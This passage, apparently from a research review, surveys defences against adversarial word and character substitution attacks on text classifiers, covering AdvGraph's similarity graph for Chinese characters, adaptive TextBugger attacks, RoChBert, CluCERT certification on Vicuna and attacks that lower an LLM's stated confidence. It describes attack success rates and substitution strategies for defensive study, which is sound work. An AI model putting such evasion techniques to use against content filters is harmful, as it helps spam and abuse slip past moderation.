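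Their defence, AdvGraph, links characters that sound alike or look alike. Two characters count as sounding alike if their spellings in pinyin, the standard romanisation, are the same or differ by one deleted letter. AdvGraph also links each character to the ten that look most similar. It measures this similarity with a small network trained on 10,000 hand-labelled triplets of character images, using a triplet loss like the one used in FTML.

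The standard method node2vec turns the graph into vectors by taking walks along its links, so that characters with similar surroundings get similar vectors. These can include characters with no direct link, such as 微 and 崴, which spammers often swap. AdvGraph leaves the ordinary character vectors unchanged and adds the graph vectors as a second embedding. The classifier processes the two separately and then joins the results.

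The first test used 1,000 spam advertisements and 1,000 negative film comments, all disguised by real users. The defence raised a CNN's accuracy from 63.0% to 91.6% on the advertisements and from 66.9% to 85.7% on the comments. Accuracy on ordinary texts stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the undefended model's. This is strong evidence against the shared-list objection, because the users chose their substitutions without consulting the graph. The objection is also weaker for characters in general, since an attacker has less freedom when substitutes must look or sound similar than when they must have a similar meaning.

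In the adaptive test, TextBugger could query the whole defended system and change up to four words in each text. The defence cut TextBugger's success rate against a bidirectional LSTM from about 76% on both tasks to 39% and 40%. A program that corrects spelling before classification shows why this second test was necessary. It had raised the LSTM's accuracy on the disguised advertisements from 61.8% to 74.3%, but it lowered the adaptive attack's success rate only to between 72% and 74%, because the attacker found changes that the program couldn't repair.

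Later researchers applied the idea to language models. *RoChBert* (2022) extended the graph from 3,000 to 7,707 characters and used it with BERT. *Enhance Robustness of Language Models Against Variation Attack through Graph Integration* (2024) added a similar graph to several Chinese language models and made them all more robust. The 2024 paper leaves word substitution to future work.

### Large language models

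Most research on these defences, including the recent work of Bouri and Saoud, still uses small models and old attacks. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) covers BERT, RoBERTa and Flan-T5, which have 110 to 250 million parameters. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) explains that the attacks are old because TextAttack, the toolkit most researchers use, has limited support for newer ones.

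Small models remain easy to fool, although how easy depends heavily on which substitutes the attacker may use. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), a BERT classifier of biased text had an accuracy of 78.0% on unaltered text, 26.0% under TextFooler, and 58.2% under A2T, which has stricter similarity rules.

Formento and colleagues regard BERT and RoBERTa as affordable stand-ins for large language models, and cite reports that attacks on the small models also work on large ones. These reports make the weakness relevant to large models, but don't show that the same defences would work on them.

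*CluCERT* (2025) directly measures the robustness of Vicuna, an open large language model, in classifying film-review sentences and news articles. The method makes 1,000 randomly altered copies of each text and uses the model's answers to calculate, at a 95% confidence level, how many words an attacker could replace without changing the label. The replacements come mainly from WordNet, with some from embedding neighbours and specialised word lists. The method doesn't change the model's word vectors, and its guarantees, like those of box training, depend on a chosen list of substitutes.

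Attackers can also target the confidence a model reports rather than its label. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies word changes, including synonym swaps, that lower the confidence a large language model reports in its answer. Such an attack could leave a classifier's label correct and still mislead a user who relies on the stated confidence.

No one appears to have tested SEM, DNE, ASCC, FTML or EIBC on a large language model used as a classifier. FTML would need a larger embedding table and further training, and users of a model hosted on a company's servers usually can't change its table. SEM would be the easiest to try, because it only rewrites the input text. But its published results come from classifiers trained on rewritten text, so its effect on the accuracy of a model without that training is unknown.
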